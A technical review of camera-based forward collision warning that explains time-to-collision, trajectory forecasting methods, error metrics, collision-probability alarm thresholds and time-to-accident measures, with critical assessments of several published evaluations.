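Time-to-collision (TTC) can be calculated from the growth of a vehicle's image without knowing its distance. If the image grows by 5% in a tenth of a second, TTC is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 seconds. *Event-Aided Time-to-Collision Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes this comparison of successive images as the most widely studied way to get TTC from one camera. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) uses the same relation to calculate closing speed by multiplying distance by the rate of growth. A vehicle 50 metres away whose image is growing by 10% a second is therefore closing at 5 metres per second.

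A longer interval between the two frames makes the TTC estimate much steadier. For the stopped car 60 metres ahead, a one-pixel error gave a TTC of 1.3 or 9.9 seconds when the frames were a tenth of a second apart. When they are half a second apart, the same error gives 1.7 or 2.2 seconds, compared with a true value of 1.9.

The outline can also change for reasons unrelated to distance. When the car ahead begins to turn off the road, its side comes into view. If that widens its box by 10% in half a second, the formula gives a TTC of 5 seconds even if the gap is not shrinking. Measuring height instead of width largely avoids this error.

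A vehicle's growth in the image does not by itself show whether the paths will meet, so *Forward collision warning with a single camera* (Dagan, Mano and colleagues) also estimates a possible collision course from the size and position of vehicles in the image. Position helps because a vehicle on a collision course stays at nearly the same place in the image as it grows, if both vehicles hold their speed and course. An oncoming car in the next lane moves outwards, from 58 pixels off centre at 60 metres to 117 at 30 metres.

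A neural network can also learn to predict time to collision directly from video. *Forecasting Time-to-Collision from Monocular Video* (2019) did this for a suitcase-shaped robot moving among pedestrians indoors. The dataset contained more than 13,000 video segments for training and testing, and the average error on the test videos was 0.75 seconds. Every segment ended with a person close to the camera, so the experiment could not measure how the network responds to people who pass safely.

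### Extending the path with simple physics

Once the software has a position and speed for each vehicle, the simplest forecast assumes constant velocity. Phillips and colleagues project every detected vehicle forward in time at its present relative velocity until it hits the driver's car, using assumed vehicle sizes, or until ten seconds have passed. They calculate the risk as 1 divided by the shortest time to collision, or zero if no vehicle hits the car.

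Ten seconds is a very long horizon for a constant-velocity forecast, because an error of 1 metre per second in speed becomes an error of 10 metres in position. Even with perfect measurements, the forecast fails when a driver brakes or turns. A vehicle with acceleration *a* in any direction is about ½*at*² from its forecast position after *t* seconds. For a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the error is 1.5 metres after one second, 6 metres after two and 13.5 metres after three. Turning into a side road at 10 metres per second produces almost the same errors.

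A common improvement is to assume a constant turn rate and acceleration. With speed v, turn rate ω (in radians per second) and no acceleration, the vehicle moves (v/ω)·sin(ωt) metres forward and (v/ω)·(1 − cos(ωt)) metres sideways in t seconds. This forecast follows a car round a bend, but it keeps curving after the driver has straightened up. It also needs an acceleration, which requires differencing the distances twice. At 50 metres, a one-pixel error in the latest of three measurements taken a tenth of a second apart gives a false acceleration of about 190 metres per second squared, so the measurements need heavy filtering.

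Assuming that a car will keep its current velocity is still hard to beat over short horizons. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested models that predict the path of the car carrying the cameras. Over three seconds, the constant-velocity assumption gave a lower average error than every model that did not receive the car's own motion as an input. One model, Epona, beat constant velocity at intersections in some versions, but did worse in ordinary and night-time scenes, where the car mostly kept moving as before.

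### Forecasters that learn

Learned forecasters use recordings of ordinary traffic to learn how vehicles move. A recurrent network reads a vehicle's past positions one at a time and updates a list of numbers, its internal state, at each step. A second network then predicts future positions from the final state, also one at a time. A transformer compares all the past moments with one another at once, so it does not have to carry early signs of a manoeuvre through a long series of updates.

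*AeroCast* (2026) compared a transformer with recurrent networks on flying obstacles rather than cars. All the methods had similarly low errors when predicting less than one second ahead. Beyond two seconds, the recurrent networks' errors grew faster than the transformer's. The paper suggests that the transformer made better use of early signs of a manoeuvre, but does not test this.

Some forecasting models predict the box that will surround a vehicle entirely within the image, which avoids the errors of converting pixels to metres. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Egocentric Vision-based Future Vehicle Localization for Intelligent Driving Assistance Systems*, recorded 230 videos at intersections in the San Francisco Bay Area. They used one second of video to predict each vehicle's box over the next second. The table gives the average error in the box's position at the end of that second,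 in pixels, on images 1,280 pixels wide.

| Method | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | 31 | 108 | 72 |
| Constant acceleration | 21 | 90 | 58 |
| Recurrent network, past boxes only | 24 | 43 | 34 |
| Recurrent network, boxes and optical flow | 17 | 33 | 26 |
| Recurrent network, boxes, flow and own car's future motion | 17 | 32 | 25 |

The advantage in the hard cases is exaggerated because Yao and colleagues defined a case as hard when the constant-acceleration forecast had an above-average error. In the easy cases, that forecast was slightly better than the network that used only boxes. Over all cases, the best network more than halved the constant-acceleration error, and optical flow accounted for much of its advantage over the boxes-only version.

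The last row uses the car's planned path as an input. An automated car can supply this path, but a driver-assistance system cannot, because the driver decides where to go. Removing this input increased the prediction error by less than one pixel.

Errors in pixels are hard to relate to danger because the same error corresponds to a larger distance when the vehicle is farther away. On the example camera, a sideways error of 25 pixels is half a metre for a vehicle 20 metres away and 1.25 metres for one 50 metres away. Box forecasts also tend to look only a short time ahead. Fang and colleagues put the usual horizon at about half a second for a related method that also uses optical flow and the camera's own motion. That method detects accidents by checking whether vehicles depart from their forecast positions, so it can work with a horizon far too short for warning a driver.

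### Average errors and rare large ones

Researchers usually score forecasts by displacement, the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean displacement over all time steps in the forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) is the displacement at the last one. If a forecast is off by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.6 metres after one, two and three seconds, its ADE is 0.8 metres and FDE is 1.6 metres.

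A low average error can hide failures. If one forecaster is off by 0.5 metres in each of 100 encounters, and another is off by 0.3 metres in 98 of them and 10 metres in the other two, the second has the lower average error, 0.49 metres. But only its two 10-metre errors are large enough to turn a safe pass into a predicted crash or the reverse.

Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, measured both kinds of error using drone recordings of pedestrians at one intersection in Aachen, Germany. Recurrent networks used 1.6 seconds of each pedestrian's walking to predict their path over the next 2.4 seconds. The test set had 59,095 forecasts.

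| Network | ADE | FDE | Forecasts with ADE over 1 m | Forecasts with FDE over 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only, standard training | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 247 | 7,521 |
| Positions only, extra penalty for large errors | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 161 | 6,033 |
| Positions, TTC and crossing zones, same penalty | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 107 | 5,655 |

The best network had an average final error of half a metre, but almost one forecast in ten ended more than a metre from the pedestrian. Between the first and last rows, ADE fell by 12% and the number of forecasts with an ADE above one metre fell by 57%. During training, the penalty made an error of more than one metre along either axis count only 1.2 times as much as usual.

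The counts of rare errors are less reliable than the size of the test set suggests, because the forecasts started 0.2 seconds apart along the same walks and a few unusual pedestrians could account for many of the 247. Avineri and colleagues also acknowledge that one metre is their own tolerance, not an established safety limit.

The third network received the TTC to as many as nine vehicles and whether the pedestrian was in one of four crossing areas. In an earlier comparison, adding these numbers directly to the positions raised ADE from 0.21 to 1.56 metres. The network did well only when it first compressed them separately. The data coding may have contributed to the higher error, because empty vehicle slots contained a zero, which as a TTC would mean an immediate collision.

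### Several possible futures

A car approaching a junction may go straight on or turn right. A network trained to predict one path by minimising its average squared error tends to predict a path between the two, which no driver would follow. Many forecasters therefore predict several paths, each with a probability. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which combines cameras with lidar, predicts six paths over six seconds for each road user.

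When a forecaster predicts several paths, researchers usually score only the one closest to what happened and report its errors as minADE and minFDE. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) lists two further measures. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the paths ends within two metres of the actual endpoint. The Brier score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the best path. If the car turns right and the forecaster gave that path a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.64, compared with 0.01 for a probability of 0.9.

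Scoring only the best predicted path is a poor way to evaluate a warning system. A forecaster could predict one path correctly, add five that swerve into the driver's lane, and still get an excellent minADE. Avineri and colleagues cite work by Dendorfer that criticises best-path scores for overlooking unrealistic alternatives. The Brier score penalises the wrong paths only indirectly, because any probability given to them is taken from the right one.

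Phillips and colleagues generated alternative futures by simulating the surrounding traffic many times with standard car-following and lane-changing models, then averaged the risk over the simulations. This took about 106 milliseconds per frame, compared with 0.4 for the constant-velocity method. They found the results more interesting but less stable over time, and did not test whether either method predicted collisions.

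### Camera-only forecasts and longer horizons

Recent systems often replace the separate steps with one network that predicts paths from images. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes these systems as learning a single function from raw sensor data to future positions. Training the steps together can reduce the errors that build up from one step to the next, according to *Unified Human Localization and Trajectory Prediction with Monocular Vision* (2025), a paper on forecasting people's paths from one camera.

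*FocalAD* (2025) uses several cameras around the car and no lidar. On nuScenes, a set of city recordings from Boston and Singapore, its minADE was 0.61 metres and its minFDE was 0.95 metres. Its miss rate was 13.4%, so in about one case in seven none of its predicted paths ended near the vehicle's actual endpoint. City recordings contain many parked and waiting vehicles, which are easy to forecast and lower the average error.

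These scores also leave out vehicles that the cameras never detected, and *Divide and Merge* (2025) points out that minADE ignores false detections too. A better detector can even worsen minADE, because the additional vehicles it finds are the difficult ones, with short histories and less accurate positions. *Divide and Merge* therefore relies mainly on a score that also penalises false detections. Its system improved on the earlier UniAD by 8% for cars and 15% for pedestrians on that score, but its minADE for cars did not improve.

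Forecasts become less accurate further into the future, even when the starting positions are perfect. *Single-Eye View* (2026) uses half a second of video from one forward-facing camera to predict the next 1.5 seconds. The differences between the methods it compared widened towards the end of the forecast. Every method received the correct past bounding boxes, so the results exclude detection and tracking errors.

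In a car, those mistakes add to the forecasting error. With the typical speed error that Kampelmühler and colleagues found beyond 45 metres, a constant-velocity forecast is off by about 5 metres along the road after three seconds. Sideways errors are smaller, but two cars that meet in neighbouring lanes may have only 1.7 metres between them. At 50 metres, an error of one pixel sideways is 5 centimetres. Over a tenth of a second without filtering, that becomes a false drift of half a metre per second, which puts the forecast 1.5 metres to one side after three seconds.

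## From predicted paths to a warning

A warning system has to decide several times a second, from the predicted positions, whether to warn the driver. The simplest way is to apply a distance test to those positions instead of the present ones. This can remove a false alarm about an oncoming car in the next lane, but only if the car is predicted to stay in its lane and the threshold is smaller than the space between the two cars as they pass.

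### Distance tests on predicted paths

According to Fang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues in 2003 extended the path of each vehicle in surveillance video and predicted a collision if two extended paths came closer than a vehicle's diagonal. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has a diagonal of 4.85 metres, and no point on it is more than half that distance from its centre. Two such cars therefore cannot touch, whatever their angle, while their centres are more than 4.85 metres apart, so the test misses no collisions if the forecasts are right.

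The test raises false alarms because most cars that pass within a diagonal of each other do not touch. Cars side by side touch only when their centres are 1.8 metres apart, and neighbouring lanes usually keep the centres about 3.5 metres apart. The test therefore flags every oncoming car in the next lane and every car that overtakes, even when the forecasts are perfect. A threshold of 3 metres would not flag those cars, but it would miss some collisions at junctions, where the corners of two cars crossing at right angles can touch with the centres more than 4 metres apart.

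Timing can also cause false alarms, because two paths can cross without the vehicles meeting. *Infrastructure-Based LiDAR Collision Detection Using Trajectory Prediction and Geometric Intersection Analysis* (Al-Shimaysawee, Al-Dabbagh and Jabbar, 2026) assumes constant velocity for every road user at a simulated junction. The system warns if two predicted paths cross, if they come within 2 metres of each other, or if two predicted boxes overlap at the same moment. The formulas for the first two checks do not require the vehicles to be in the same place at the same time.

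Suppose two cars approach a crossing point at right angles, both at 10 metres per second, one 5 metres away and the other 18. The first car passes the point after 0.5 seconds and is 13 metres beyond it when the second arrives at 1.8 seconds. The system still warns, because the paths cross within a two-second horizon. When one car follows another, the same formulas act as a headway test, because a car 15 metres behind at that speed will reach the leader's current position within two seconds.

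Better forecasts do not remove the problem if the test applied to them is still crude. *COLLIDE-PRED* (Chavan, Saad and Chakraborty, 2021) uses a transformer to predict paths in surveillance video. The system looks for road users who have strayed from their earlier forecasts, then checks whether their predicted paths intersect anyone else's. In the eight videos reported, it predicted every collision, but only 0.12 to 0.9 seconds ahead, with false positives of 12% to 45%. Chavan and colleagues do not explain what those percentages are shares of. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network reduced false positives in all eight videos but cut the average warning time from 0.42 to 0.2 seconds.

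### Learned patterns of motion

Hu and colleagues (2004) learned how vehicles move through the scene instead of relying on direct distances between extended paths. They tracked vehicles by fitting three-dimensional models to the video and gave the resulting paths to a self-organising neural network. Such a network stores a set of typical paths and moves the most similar ones a little closer to each new example. *Learning activity patterns using fuzzy self-organizing neural network* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2004) explains the learning method, which does not need labelled paths.

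To forecast a vehicle's path, the system matches the part driven so far against the typical paths, and then calculates the probability of an accident. On a bend, the typical path follows the road, so the system should not predict that an oncoming car will continue into the opposite lane. Fang and colleagues describe the method slightly differently, as flagging vehicles whose movement fits no learned pattern, but that version would also flag a harmless U-turn.

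*Vision-Based Traffic Conflict Detection Using Trajectory Learning and Prediction* sorts recorded paths into groups and fits a hidden Markov model to each group. The model represents a manoeuvre as a series of stages, such as approaching, slowing and turning, with a probability of moving from each stage to the next. The method then estimates the probability of a conflict from the predicted paths.

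Both methods suit a fixed camera, which can collect thousands of paths through the same junction. A camera in a car keeps recording new roads, so a driver-assistance system needs patterns that carry over between roads. Learned forecasters are meant to provide them.

### Collision probability

Reachability analysis allows for uncertainty by considering everything a vehicle could physically do. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* calls this approach over-conservative and warns that it can produce false alarms. In the earlier example, the oncoming car is 1.2 seconds away. If it swerved at 7 metres per second squared, it would move 5 metres sideways in that time, far more than the 1.7 metres between the two cars. Any oncoming car could do the same, so the analysis would flag nearly all of them. The paper therefore uses reachability only to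 clear encounters that are certainly safe, and estimates a probability for the rest.

Sampling is the most direct way to estimate that probability. In the procedure Motro and colleagues describe, the software draws a random starting state for each vehicle, within the measurement uncertainty, and moves the vehicles forward one time step at a time, with random variation in their motion. If the outlines of two vehicles overlap at any step, that future counts as a collision. After many repetitions, the share of futures with a collision is the estimated collision probability.

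The time steps have to be short enough not to skip over a collision. Two cars that meet head-on at a closing speed of 50 metres per second overlap for about 0.18 seconds, so a check every 0.3 seconds can miss the collision. A margin around each vehicle also prevents such misses, but it adds false alarms.

The collision probability depends heavily on how accurate the forecast is. The table below gives the probability that the driver's car overlaps a stopped car directly ahead, and the probability that it overlaps an oncoming car whose centre line is 3.5 metres to the side. The table assumes normally distributed sideways errors and cars 1.8 metres wide.

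| Typical sideways error (standard deviation) | Stopped car ahead | Oncoming car in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | over 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 1.0 m | 93% | 4.5% |
| 1.5 m | 77% | 13% |
| 2.0 m | 63% | 19% |
| 3.0 m | 45% | 25% |

As the error grows, the estimated probability of a collision falls for the real danger and rises for the safe pass. With an error of half a metre, almost any warning threshold separates the two, but with an error of 3 metres the threshold has to lie between 25% and 45%.

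The figures for the oncoming car are also far too high for real traffic. Drivers meet thousands of oncoming cars without being hit, so the true risk of each meeting is far below 4.5%. The calculation treats measurement error as real movement of the car and ignores that drivers correct their steering to stay in lane. A forecaster that has learned that drivers do this would produce a narrower spread and a more realistic probability.

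### The alarm threshold

Motro and colleagues derive the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the collision probability, M the cost of a missed collision and F the cost of a false alarm. A correct decision costs nothing. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. If it sounds the alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

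which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (M + F).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should warn when the probability of an accident exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At a probability of 5%, the expected loss is 0.5 for staying silent and 0.95 for warning, in units of one false alarm, so the system stays silent. At 20%, the expected loss is 2 for staying silent and 0.8 for warning, so it warns. The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad.

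A low threshold means that most borderline alarms are false. At a threshold of 1/11, the system is right to warn when the probability is just above that value, but about ten out of eleven such alarms will be false. It would also warn about the oncoming car in the table once the typical sideways error exceeded about 1.3 metres.

The rule assumes that a correct alarm always prevents all the harm from a collision, but an alarm may come too late or the driver may not respond. If alarms prevent only half of the collisions they correctly predict, the benefit of warning is halved and the threshold becomes F ÷ (0.5M + F), which is 1/6 when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although a driver who has heard many may stop paying attention to them.

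Motro and colleagues compared methods of estimating collision probability by simulating a car turning left across oncoming traffic, with collisions possible within one second. They measured each method against an optimal alarm that used 20,000 samples. The penalty for a miss was ten times that for a false alarm, and the optimal alarm's average penalty was 0.120 per encounter. Sampling 100 futures added only 0.002 to this penalty and took 8 milliseconds.

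Using a single future, in which each vehicle goes to its average predicted position, raised the loss by 0.089, or about three-quarters. When a miss was penalized 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the single-future alarm's loss was about eight times that of the optimal alarm. The single-future alarm did well only when the two mistakes were penalized equally, presumably because it tends to warn when a collision is more likely than not. A distance test on one predicted path has the same weakness, since it cannot trigger a warning for a collision that is unlikely but serious.

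### Where the driver is looking

At a junction, a warning system needs to predict where the driver is about to go as well as what other road users will do, because the danger depends on both. *Visual Area of Interests based Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) predicts the path of the driver's car from the driver's gaze, the car's recent motion and video of the road ahead.

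Five people with an average age of 22 drove in a simulator for 57 minutes in total, making 203 turns, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their gaze usually moved towards the turn 0.6 to 2.1 seconds before they began to steer. The system uses one network to estimate the probability that the driver will go straight, turn left or turn right. A second network predicts a three-second path for each option, and the system keeps the path of the most likely one. With gaze and video, the first network recognised a turn on average 0.925 seconds before steering began, compared with 0.24 seconds after steering began when it used only the car's motion.

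Zhang and colleagues measured how far off the predicted positions tended to be at each future moment. They drew random positions from that spread, placed an outline of the car at each one, and calculated the share that overlapped a pedestrian. They took the highest share over the next 2.1 seconds as the collision probability. The alarm sounded if this probability exceeded 40% in three successive checks, a tenth of a second apart.

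Zhang and colleagues tested their system on a separate five-minute simulated drive with 21 turns, 16 of which led to a collision with a pedestrian. They compared it with a physics-based forecast, which assumes a constant turn rate and acceleration, and with a network that predicts several paths without using gaze. All three detected all 16 collisions.

| Forecast | Final error at 2.1 s | Final error at 3 s | Warnings | False alarms |
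|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant turn rate and acceleration | 1.50 m | 3.47 m | 26 | 10 |
| Several paths, without gaze | 1.51 m | 2.14 m | 17 | 1 |
| Path chosen with the help of gaze | 0.41 m | 0.78 m | 16 | 0 |

In one right turn, the driver's gaze moved about a second before the steering began. Halfway through that second, the physics forecast still pointed straight ahead, towards a pedestrian who was not on the car's actual path. The multi-path network gave nearly equal probabilities to going straight (36.6%) and turning right (36.2%). Both methods raised a false alarm about that pedestrian during the turn. The gaze-based system had already predicted the turn, and it detected the real danger, from a second pedestrian, 3 seconds before the collision.

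Some of the drop in false alarms between the first two rows of the table probably came from the decision rule rather than from better forecasts. At 2.1 seconds, the limit of the risk calculation, the physics forecast and the multi-path network had almost identical errors, yet the physics method raised ten false alarms and the multi-path method raised one. The physics method warned whenever its single path met a pedestrian. The multi-path method multiplied the collision probability on each path by the probability of that path and added up the results.

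The gaze-based system does not sum the risks of its predicted paths. If it gave a 60% probability to going straight and 40% to a right turn that would certainly hit a pedestrian, it would ignore the turn, even though the summed risk would be 40%. This matters little as long as the system predicts the driver's intention correctly, as it did for at least 97% of the moments in each category. A threshold of 40% is also high for a safety system. By the formula of Motro and colleagues, it is the right choice only if a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

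The test is far too small to establish a false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 36 false alarms an hour, a five-minute test would have a 5% chance of producing none. Detecting all 16 collisions is likewise consistent with a true recall of about 83%. Three-quarters of the turns ended in a collision, a rate no real driver experiences, and the speed was only about 36 km/h. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the test driver, who may have been one of the five whose driving trained the networks.

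The reported forecast errors may also be too low. The 34,220 recordings for training and testing are five-second windows that start a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows are nearly identical. If Zhang and colleagues divided them at random, they tested the networks on almost the same moments they had trained them on. The car's position and speed came from the simulator, not a camera. A real system would also need a second camera or an eye tracker pointed at the driver. It would probably help least when the driver is distracted, because the driver's gaze then gives little information about the road.

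### A threshold that moves

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning*, report results that look good enough for use in a real car. Their forward collision warning system had a false alarm rate of 8.2% and warned 2.8 seconds ahead on average, compared with 18.7% and 2.1 seconds for a warning based on an improved TTC formula.

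The system predicts the paths of nearby vehicles with a network that uses attention, which gives more weight to the neighbours and past moments that matter most for the forecast. It then computes a risk score from three parts: one that rises as the smallest predicted distance and the predicted time to collision fall, one based on relative speed and acceleration, and one based on the curve of the road. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds the average of its last 50 values by a set number of standard deviations, 2.2 in the best version.

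After a driver has been tailgating for some time, the average score is high and the moving threshold rises with it, so the same dangerous gap no longer sets off the alarm. On an empty road, where the score hardly varies, a small rise can be enough to trigger it. A score that climbs in a straight line through all 50 values never triggers the alarm, because the latest value is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average.

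The system also gives a range for each predicted position, intended to contain the true one 90% of the time. The network first predicts a lower and an upper limit. Hu, Shi and colleagues then check separate recordings to see how far the true positions fall outside the limits, and widen the limits by the amount needed to reach 90%. This raised the actual coverage from 87.5% to 91.3%. The guarantee holds only on average over all traffic, so if one moment in a hundred is dangerous, the ranges could miss the true position in every dangerous moment and still contain it more than 90% of the time overall.

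The warning results are hard to interpret. Hu, Shi and colleagues describe three datasets, which contain recordings of pedestrians and of highway traffic in the United States and Germany, none filmed from a car. They do not explain how they chose the test cases for warnings, what counted as a dangerous event, or which moment the 2.8 seconds are measured from. The forecasts reach only 1.2 seconds ahead, so they cannot show a collision 2.8 seconds away, and the early warnings must depend on extrapolation or on the other parts of the score.

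Some of the numbers also conflict. A recall of 89.6% means the system missed 10.4% of dangerous events, but the reported miss rate is 6.8%. Removing one attention module raised the average forecast error by 26%, and removing another raised it by 34%, yet the combined score for precision and recall stayed at 0.912 in both cases. Either the forecasts hardly affect the warnings or the researchers did not recalculate the warning score after removing the modules.

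The 8.2% false-alarm rate is unclear unless we know what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of five-second clips, it amounts to about 59 false alarms an hour. If it is a percentage of moments a tenth of a second apart, the alarm would sound falsely at almost 3,000 moments an hour. The system may well be better than a fixed TTC threshold, but these results are weak evidence of how it would perform in a car.

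### How far ahead to look

A longer prediction horizon can allow earlier warnings but makes the forecast less reliable. Al-Shimaysawee and colleagues measured the effect by running the same distance and overlap tests on 50 simulated accidents with three horizons.

| Horizon | Accidents caught | Accidents missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 37 | 9 | 13 | 74% | 80% |
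| 2 s | 40 | 5 | 17 | 70% | 89% |
| 3 s | 44 | 5 | 36 | 55% | 90% |

Extending the prediction horizon from one second to two caught more accidents and added four false alarms. A three-second horizon hardly changed recall and more than doubled the false alarms. Al-Shimaysawee and colleagues attribute this to the constant-velocity assumption. The crossing-path check probably contributes too, since longer paths cross more often even if the vehicles pass at different times.

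The counts are rough. The accidents caught and missed add up to 46, 45 and 49 in the three rows, although each row should cover the same 50 recordings. A warning also counted as correct if an accident occurred anywhere in the recording. In an informal review, most warnings came within about a second before or after the collision, so some of those counted as correct came after it. The recordings last about five seconds each, so 17 false alarms is roughly four a minute, although the roadside sensor watches the whole junction rather than one car's surroundings.

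A better forecaster can reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Motro and colleagues tested their optimal alarm on the left-turn scenario at horizons of 1 and 2.5 seconds. The alarm used the same model of motion that generated the simulated encounters, so no other rule could have done better on average with the same information. With a miss weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, lengthening the horizon raised the share of missed collisions from 13.5% to 22.1%, and the share of safe encounters that set off the alarm from 7.0% to 17.4%. Given these shares and the number of collisions in each scenario, about two in three alarms were false at 1 second and three in four at 2.5 seconds. The simulated vehicles always came close to each other, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary driving, though the proportion of false alarms would also rise with the horizon there.

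How far ahead the system must predict depends on speed. A driver approaching a stationary car needs at least 2.2 seconds of warning at 36 km/h and 3.3 seconds at 90 km/h. The 2.1-second horizon that Zhang and colleagues used is nearly enough for their slow urban drive. On a fast road it would be too short to prevent the crash, so the system would have to rely on forecasts of three seconds or more, which have much larger errors.

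The system can also wait and check again, since it makes a new forecast every fraction of a second. Zhang and colleagues required three successive readings above the threshold, which delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds. Each further check makes the forecast more certain, but at 90 km/h every half-second of waiting leaves the driver 12.5 metres less to stop.

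## Time-to-accident and how it is measured

Waiting for a more certain forecast leaves less time for a warning, so researchers also measure how early the alarm sounds. Time-to-accident (TTA) is the time from when the risk score first reaches the alarm threshold to when the accident occurs. Chan and colleagues defined it this way for dashcam video in 2016, and later papers have mostly kept the definition.

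### TTA and time-to-collision

Researchers calculate time-to-accident (TTA) afterwards, on a recording that contains an accident. Time-to-collision (TTC) is a forecast made during the drive, whether or not an accident follows. For example, an oncoming car in the next lane that passes safely can have a TTC of 1.2 seconds, but it has no TTA.

TTC and TTA can differ for the same alarm. In the example of the stopped car, the alarm sounded at a TTC of 2.4 seconds. The driver took 1.5 seconds to react and braked for 1.1 seconds before hitting the car, so the TTA was 2.6 seconds, longer than the TTC because braking delayed the collision. A driver who reacted in half a second would have stopped about three metres short, and the alarm would have no TTA because there would be no collision. This problem seldom arises in dashcam research, because researchers run the system on old recordings and no driver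 hears the alarm.

Road safety researchers also use "time-to-accident" for a different measure. According to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Hydén's time-to-accident is the time from the start of an evasive manoeuvre to the collision. For the driver who braked too late, that would be 1.1 seconds.

### One video at two thresholds

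The table shows an invented five-second clip in which a system scores the danger every half second.

| Time | What happens | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Clear road | 0.1 |
| 0.5 s | A scooter comes alongside | 0.2 |
| 1.0 s | The scooter cuts in close ahead | 0.5 |
| 1.5 s | The scooter pulls away | 0.2 |
| 2.0 s | Clear road | 0.1 |
| 2.5 s | Clear road | 0.1 |
| 3.0 s | A car waits in a side road | 0.2 |
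| 3.5 s | The car starts to pull out (anomaly onset) | 0.4 |
| 4.0 s | The car enters the lane | 0.7 |
| 4.5 s | The car blocks the lane | 0.9 |
| 5.0 s | Collision | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the alarm sounds at 4.0 seconds and the TTA is 1.0 second. With a threshold of 0.35, the score first reaches the threshold at 1.0 second, so the TTA is 4.0 seconds. The scooter triggered this earlier alarm before the car that caused the crash had moved, so the three extra seconds did not warn the driver about that car.

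Fang and colleagues point out a related weakness. Because TTA depends only on the first time the score reaches the threshold, a score that spikes and falls back gets the same TTA as one that stays high until the crash.

### Averaging over videos and thresholds

Papers usually report a mean time-to-accident (mTTA), but they calculate it in different ways. Chan and colleagues averaged only over the accident videos that set off an alarm. *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (2020) sets TTA to zero for missed accidents and includes them in the mean. If a system warns 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 seconds ahead in three videos and misses the accident in a fourth, the mean is 1.6 seconds by the first method and 1.2 seconds by the second.

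Leaving missed events out of the average warning time can make a weaker system seem to warn earlier. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of a network built at Nexar. The largest warned before 91.3% of events, by an average of 1.31 seconds, and the smallest warned before 85.5%, by an average of 1.46 seconds. Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute this to a selection effect, in which the small network catches only clear cases, which tend to develop slowly, while the large one also catches cases that leave little time.

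That explanation is probably incomplete. Counting misses as zero narrows the gap, but the smallest network still has the higher figure, at about 1.25 seconds compared with 1.20 for the largest. The small network also seems to sound the alarm more readily, which tends to make alarms earlier. It raised a false alarm on 12.2% of the safe clips from Nexar's public challenge, compared with 4.6% for the large one.

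Many papers also average TTA over alarm thresholds. *Agent-Centric Risk Assessment* (2017) proposed averaging it over the levels of recall that different thresholds produce. *ROAR* (2025) averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a method Fang and colleagues also describe. *LATTE* (2025) instead gives a formula that averages over accident videos. *NSF-HRPT* (2026) also averages over accident videos, but measures TTA from the first "valid" warning, which it defines by its own criterion.

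Averaging TTA over thresholds makes the result depend on the scale of the score. In the invented clip, the TTA is 5 seconds for thresholds up to 0.1, 4.5 seconds from 0.1 to 0.2, 4 seconds from 0.2 to 0.5, 1 second from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.5 seconds from 0.7 to 0.9, and zero above that. Weighted by the width of each range, the mean is 2.45 seconds. If the software replaced every score with its square root, the mean would rise to 3.4 seconds. The system would be no more useful, because each threshold on the new scale produces the same alarms as a corresponding threshold on the old one.

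Fang and colleagues found that different versions of a model can have similar mTTAs, and they consider TTA at a single threshold, generally 0.5, a fairer measure. But this measure also depends on how each model scales its scores, since a threshold of 0.5 may be strict for one model and lax for another.

TTA at 80% recall avoids this problem. Researchers lower the threshold until the system catches 80% of the accidents, then average the TTAs at that setting. Chan and colleagues got their headline figure of 1.86 seconds this way. Systems compared at this setting catch the same share of accidents but may raise different numbers of false alarms.

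### The alarm that is always on

A system that sounds the alarm from the first frame of every video has the highest possible TTA. In the clips of Chan and colleagues, the accident occupies the last 10 of 100 frames, at 20 frames a second, so an alarm that is always on would have a TTA of 4.5 seconds. Fixing the recall at 80% would not solve this problem, because a system that sounded the alarm immediately in a random 80% of clips would also have a TTA of 4.5 seconds, with a false alarm rate of 80%. Chan and colleagues saw this to a lesser degree in one of their simpler networks, which had longer TTAs but much lower precision.

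*BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. The researchers tested two older networks, one from the 2020 paper on uncertainty and the other from *A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents* (2021), on Nexar clips about 10 seconds long. The mTTAs were 9.1 and 9.8 seconds, which the researchers call physically implausible. They also measured average precision, which is precision averaged over the levels of recall, to see whether the networks could tell accident clips from safe ones. It was 0.48 and 0.53, on a test set in which random scores would get about 0.5. Both networks were therefore close to the alarm that is always on, although Nexar's researchers had an interest in the result and others had developed the older networks on different footage.

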